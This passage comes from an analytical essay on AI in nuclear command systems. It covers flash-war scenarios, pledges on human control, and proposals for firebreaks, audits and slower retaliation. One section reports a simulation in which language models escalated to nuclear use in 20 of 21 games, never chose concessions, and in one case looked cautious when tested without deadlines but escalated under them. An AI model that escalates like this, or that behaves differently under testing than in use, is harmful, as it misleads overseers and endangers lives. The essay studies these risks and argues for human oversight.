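Klare acknowledges that there is little public evidence about Russian and Chinese command networks. Russia opened its National Defense Control Center in Moscow in 2014. Klare describes it as a central command post that collects information from many sources, offers senior officers guidance on possible responses, and can initiate nuclear or conventional action. It may therefore be a counterpart to JADC2, but he does not establish how much of the guidance comes from AI.

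For China, Klare relies on the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military developments. It describes "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare", in which AI-enabled sensors and networks would find weak points in American forces so that Chinese units could jointly strike them. This is a plan for conventional war, and nothing in Klare's description of it concerns nuclear command. The flash war he describes would require at least two automated systems that can affect nuclear forces, and he has not shown that any exist outside Russia, where Perimeter may still be in service.

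### From advice to orders

In the July 2023 article, Klare imagines a clash between American and Chinese forces near Taiwan or in the South China Sea. As the fighting grows, JADC2 orders heavy bombardment of bases and command systems in China. China attacks American facilities in return, and JADC2 makes "a lightning decision" to retaliate with tactical nuclear weapons.

Klare's scenario no longer needs a false alarm, because the war is real from the start, but it makes several new assumptions. It assumes that JADC2 commands forces instead of advising their commanders, that its link with NC3 carries launch orders as well as data, and that JADC2 has the authority to use nuclear weapons. It also assumes that no person stops JADC2 between the first bombardment and the nuclear strike. In 2020, Klare wrote that humans would probably keep the final authority, and he cites no later decision to take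 it away from them.

Klare has evidence that the Pentagon wants machines to speed up conventional attacks. In an Army test in August 2020, sensors in Arizona tracked simulated enemy forces, and computers in Washington state processed the data and sent firing instructions to artillery back in Arizona. The sequence reportedly took less than 20 seconds. The test was a big step toward automated artillery, but it does not show that anyone intends to connect nuclear weapons in the same way.

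The warnings about flash war that Klare quotes are narrower than his own, because they concern autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre warns of catastrophe "in an instant," and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warns of unintended escalation. Autonomous weapons can already fire without human approval, while Klare's nuclear scenario has to assume that governments will allow nuclear weapons to be launched that way.

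Ford describes a more plausible route from conventional war to nuclear war. Military AI would presumably learn to win conventional battles as efficiently as possible. It might therefore recommend strikes on enemy command posts, some of which might also control nuclear forces. The enemy could conclude that it was about to lose its nuclear weapons, or even that a nuclear attack had begun. This could happen even if no machine had authority over nuclear weapons and every operator believed the war was still conventional. Ford considers this a potentially much greater risk than AI inside nuclear command. His view supports Klare's concern about JADC2, although the two disagree about the value of AI advice to a president.

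### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested what happens when AI systems control both sides of a nuclear crisis. He used the language models GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

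Payne reports that "95% of games saw tactical nuclear use", which means 20 of the 21. A game counts if either side took even one action that Payne ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher-ranked actions are threats of strategic attack, so a game could in principle count even if neither side fired a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Separately, Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as alerts and threats, in 95 percent of games.

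The rules and some of the instructions encouraged escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and territory decided who won. In one scenario, the models read that failure to strike first "means certain destruction", and in another that backing down would make allies defect. It is still striking that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, including purely symbolic ones.

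The games cannot show how likely a real command system is to start a war. As Payne says, nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and an early-warning system that combines radar and satellite data is a very different kind of program. Payne had no human players for comparison, though he cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. He also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that newer models might behave differently.

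The games are more informative about the advice a language model might give under pressure. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only 17 percent of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. But a military that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have considered it a cautious adviser, and might not have discovered that it could escalate this far until a crisis with a deadline.

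## What keeping humans in control would require

Klare ended his 2020 essay by asking American, Russian and Chinese leaders to be "very leery" of speeding up automation. Military officials had promised to test new AI rigorously, but Klare thought Congress should also ask whether each proposed system was worth having. He suggested that the three governments discuss the dangers and the technical steps that could prevent an accidental war, perhaps as part of the irregular strategic stability talks that American and Russian officials already held.

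Klare's one firm rule was that humans must keep "ultimate control" over the use of nuclear weapons. But a president who chooses from a software-generated list of responses still has ultimate control, so the rule would have allowed the arrangement the essay warned about.

### How Klare's demands grew

Eight months later, Klare's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) proposed a sequence of steps, starting with those that needed the least agreement between governments. Researchers would publicize the risks, and Congress would hold hearings. Scientists and arms control experts from the rival countries would meet privately, joined later by government advisers and former officials, and official talks would follow. Each country could also restrain itself in the hope that others would do the same, and the major powers might eventually sign nonbinding and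 then binding agreements.

Klare suggested that governments build barriers into their own decision-support systems to reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. He also suggested a code of conduct requiring humans to keep ultimate control over such systems, and a later binding agreement imposing "strict limitations" on them. The only limitation he specified for the binding agreement was, again, ultimate human control. This went further than his April rule because it covered decision-support systems as well as weapons. He did not explain what controlling a decision-support system would involve.

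In 2023 Klare took up a technical remedy proposed by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "automated escalation tripwires" that would stop command software from escalating a conflict by itself. In The Nation, he called such measures urgent and complained that the major powers were not even discussing them. Tripwires are meant to prevent flash war, but they would not stop a president from ordering a strike on bad advice, because a person would be making that decision.

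By March 2026, Klare wanted humans to keep oversight of "every step in the nuclear decision-making process". If people control only the launch order, one person has to act once, at the end of that process. Under Klare's newer rule, people would also have to check whether a satellite signal is a missile, whether several missiles amount to an attack, what the enemy intends, and which responses the president is offered. They would need time to do this and some information from outside the software they were checking.

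Klare does not explain how humans would stay in control, and at some steps they could not check the machine's work directly. No officer can recalculate a missile's path by hand while it is in the air. Oversight at that step would have to consist of testing the software beforehand and comparing its output with data from a second sensor. At later steps, such as judging intentions or choosing options, a person could still disagree with the machine's output in real time.

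### What governments have promised

France, Britain and the United States had already made a similar pledge in 2022, in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" should extend the pledge beyond the launch to warning and advice. But the paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan points out, and each government can decide which actions are critical.

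The State Department included similar language in the first draft of a 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Kimball quotes most of the other commitments in the notes to his July 2026 speech, and their scope varies considerably.

| Date | Who | What they promised or asked for | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
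| July 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| 2024 | US Congress | AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires "positive human actions" | No |
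| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | Nuclear states should publish policies that keep NC3 systems with AI under human control and oversight, and should not let them initiate decisions on nuclear use | Yes, but only as a request |
| 2026 | United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership | Unclear |
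| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, as the US Treasury Secretary described it | Human involvement in military decisions that AI makes, and no autonomous AI in major military actions | Unclear |

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is the only one of these in which China made a promise specifically about nuclear weapons. It is nonbinding and covers only the decision to use them.

The American promise of 2026 is broader, but its wording may be looser than that of the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review. The review required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, while the 2026 promise requires one for "informing and executing" them. An official could argue that a single analyst somewhere in the warning process would meet the 2026 requirement.

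Russia's statement is even vaguer. It is also hard to reconcile with Perimeter, if that system is still in service, because top leaders cannot closely oversee a system built for when they are dead or cut off.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the newest commitment on November 20, 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

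What Bessent described covers more than the 2024 statement because it extends to conventional operations. This matters because Klare expects automation to reach nuclear decisions through conventional war. But it may also require less. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and humans can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. He even phrased it as if the machine makes the decision.

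The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's remark that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but mentions no agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

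The three-way contact that Klare wanted in 2020 has at least begun. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on the same day, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) lists nuclear risks among the subjects of their agreements. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) describes the result as general language without specific steps.

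Washington and Beijing had gone a little further in September, agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A crisis line could help one government warn another that its software had made a mistake, but it would not settle how much of the work either government should give to software.

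### Why a person at the end is not enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on security and new technologies, imagines a command chain with no people in it until the very end. Software processes the satellite and radar data, decides what is happening and sends the national leader a confident recommendation, which the leader approves or rejects. This would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the leader would have no other information on which to base the decision. Though he does not oppose military AI, Lin says that existing promises "do not go far enough". He prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least make officials ask what the human is supposed to do.

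Shanahan, the retired general who had rejected an automated launch system in 2019, wrote in September 2025 that the launch decision comes at the end of a long process involving many systems that nobody thinks of as nuclear. For example, a program might misidentify an object in surveillance video, and an analyst might then use a language model to summarize the result. When the summary reached the president, perhaps nobody in the room would know that AI had contributed to it. Even a complete ban on AI inside NC3 would not prevent this, because both programs are outside NC3.

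At a minimum, Shanahan wants national security leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the preparation of nuclear options. The mistaken report about a Chinese ship in 2026 suggests that the rule should be broader, because a rule limited to nuclear options would probably not have covered that report. Shanahan himself warns that AI output produced for other purposes can enter nuclear planning "without explicit attribution".

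Human control of the launch also doesn't protect against the risks of AI that finds the other side's weapons. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot locate them. If AI made them easier to track, their owner might fear losing them and be tempted to strike first, even with humans making every decision.

### Barriers, reviews and slower retaliation

Kimball's 2026 proposals are more specific than anything Klare asked for in 2020. In his July speech, Kimball credits research by Klare and Xiaodon Liang for contributing to them. Liang coordinates the Arms Control Association's project on nuclear "firebreaks", a word Cold War strategists used for the line between conventional and nuclear war. Kimball uses it for technical barriers that stop an automated process from leading to nuclear use without human approval.

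One such barrier would keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent a false alarm or a hacker's signal from reaching the weapons directly. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Without a connection to the weapons, such a system could not have fired them, but it could still have convinced people that an attack was under way, and they could have given the order themselves.

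Software can be built to refuse any nuclear launch that lacks a human code. Kimball also wants it to block actions that lead to nuclear escalation, but barriers against those are harder to design. Ford warns that these actions could include conventional strikes on command posts that also control nuclear forces. Planners could give the software a list of such posts and require a senior officer's approval before it could recommend striking them, but this would work only if they knew which posts to list.

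The most contentious proposal is Kimball's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. He would bar the use of AI-assisted software in selecting targets for nuclear war plans and in "adaptive nuclear targeting" after a nuclear war has begun. The ban would prevent an algorithm from narrowing the president's choices or favoring the more destructive ones. It would also rule out the tool that Ford thinks could help a president spare civilians.

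Lin would draw the line between using AI to choose targets in advance, when people have time to review its work, and using it to choose them during a war, which he considers riskier. This distinction seems better than a total ban, provided that officers use the time to check. Otherwise, a mistake could stay in a war plan for years and reach the president in an option that everyone assumed somebody had examined.

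Other proposals are meant to expose problems before a crisis. Kimball wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) also calls for independent audits. Klare's flash war begins with countries that automate without telling each other how their systems work, and reporting would make that less likely. It could also correct exaggerated fears. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a rival is automating its nuclear command could be destabilizing. But governments will probably resist giving details, because a full description of a warning system would help an enemy fool it.

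A government would not need that kind of openness to conduct a fail-safe review, in which it searches its own systems for ways they could cause an accidental launch. Shanahan similarly proposes detailed studies of where AI could influence a nuclear decision, including through conventional and intelligence systems, with teams that deliberately try to make those systems fail. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan accepts that no simulation can reproduce the whole network in a real crisis. The studies would also need repeating as the software changed, but they would give Congress something definite to examine, which Klare's 2020 call for closer oversight did not.

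Kimball's remaining proposal is for nuclear states to move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. Under such plans, a president may have to launch land-based missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads can destroy them, and a mistaken warning could start a nuclear war. If the president could wait for warheads to explode before retaliating, a false alarm would become clear when none did. This safeguard would work whether the error came from AI, an old radar or a training tape, and it would remove much of the time pressure that makes automation attractive.

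Waiting to launch would also be risky, since a country that waits may lose its land-based missiles and would then depend heavily on its submarines. AI that can find submarines would increase that risk. Lin notes that a country without missiles in vulnerable silos would have no need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silos.

### Lin's case for judging each use separately

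Lin thinks officials should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each proposed use of AI in nuclear weapons, rather than accept or reject them all together. The uses range from a machine that decides to launch, which he calls absurd, to auto-complete in the word processor of someone writing a report about missiles. Most serious proposals fall between these extremes.

He considers a use less risky if it meets some of these conditions:

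- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Businesses already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can compare the output with a known right answer.
- The rest of the system still works if the AI fails.
- Some independent safeguard can limit the worst consequences of a failure.

Lin holds that a use makes more sense the more of these criteria it meets, but he does not combine them into a score because they measure different things. Predicting which missile parts are about to wear out meets them well, since a mistake usually does little harm and airlines and factories have the same problem. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control, for example by flagging warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons for a supervisor to investigate.

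Klare worries most about software that would judge an enemy's intentions during an attack and recommend a response. This use does badly on the same test because the stakes would be enormous, there would be almost no time for review, and the software would have no right answer to learn from. Lin says that judging intent is "inherently risky" and less suited to AI. His method therefore supports Klare's main warning, but not the idea that AI is dangerous wherever it is used in the nuclear system.

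They differ more over international agreements. Lin argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can detect missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI is developed indoors, much of it by civilian companies. Inspectors would have to see the code a computer was running to tell what it was doing, and a cheating government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that countries should limit their own use of AI rather than rely on such agreements.

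Klare anticipated part of this objection in December 2020, when he quoted the nuclear policy scholar James Acton. Acton argued that a pledge not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would be "enforceable" even without traditional verification, because each country could detect an intrusion and retaliate. That reasoning does not apply to decision-support systems, because nobody outside a foreign command post can tell whether its officers are following a computer's advice.

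Verification matters less when a country has its own reasons to keep a promise. Preventing its own software from starting an accidental war benefits a country whatever its rivals do. But a country that breaks a promise not to use AI to hunt a rival's submarines may gain an advantage, so Lin's doubts are most damaging to agreements of that kind. They could still affect agreements to prevent accidental war if leaders came to believe that a rival's faster, more automated system would let it win.

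A government that adopts limits on itself can also drop them. Kimball calls "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate and wants legislation as well as international agreements. The disappearance of the nuclear language from the 2023 declaration supports his view. Congress could pass a legal limit that a president could not cancel alone, but the 2024 provision Kimball quotes is a statement of policy about carrying out the president's orders. It does not restrict the advice a president receives before giving them.
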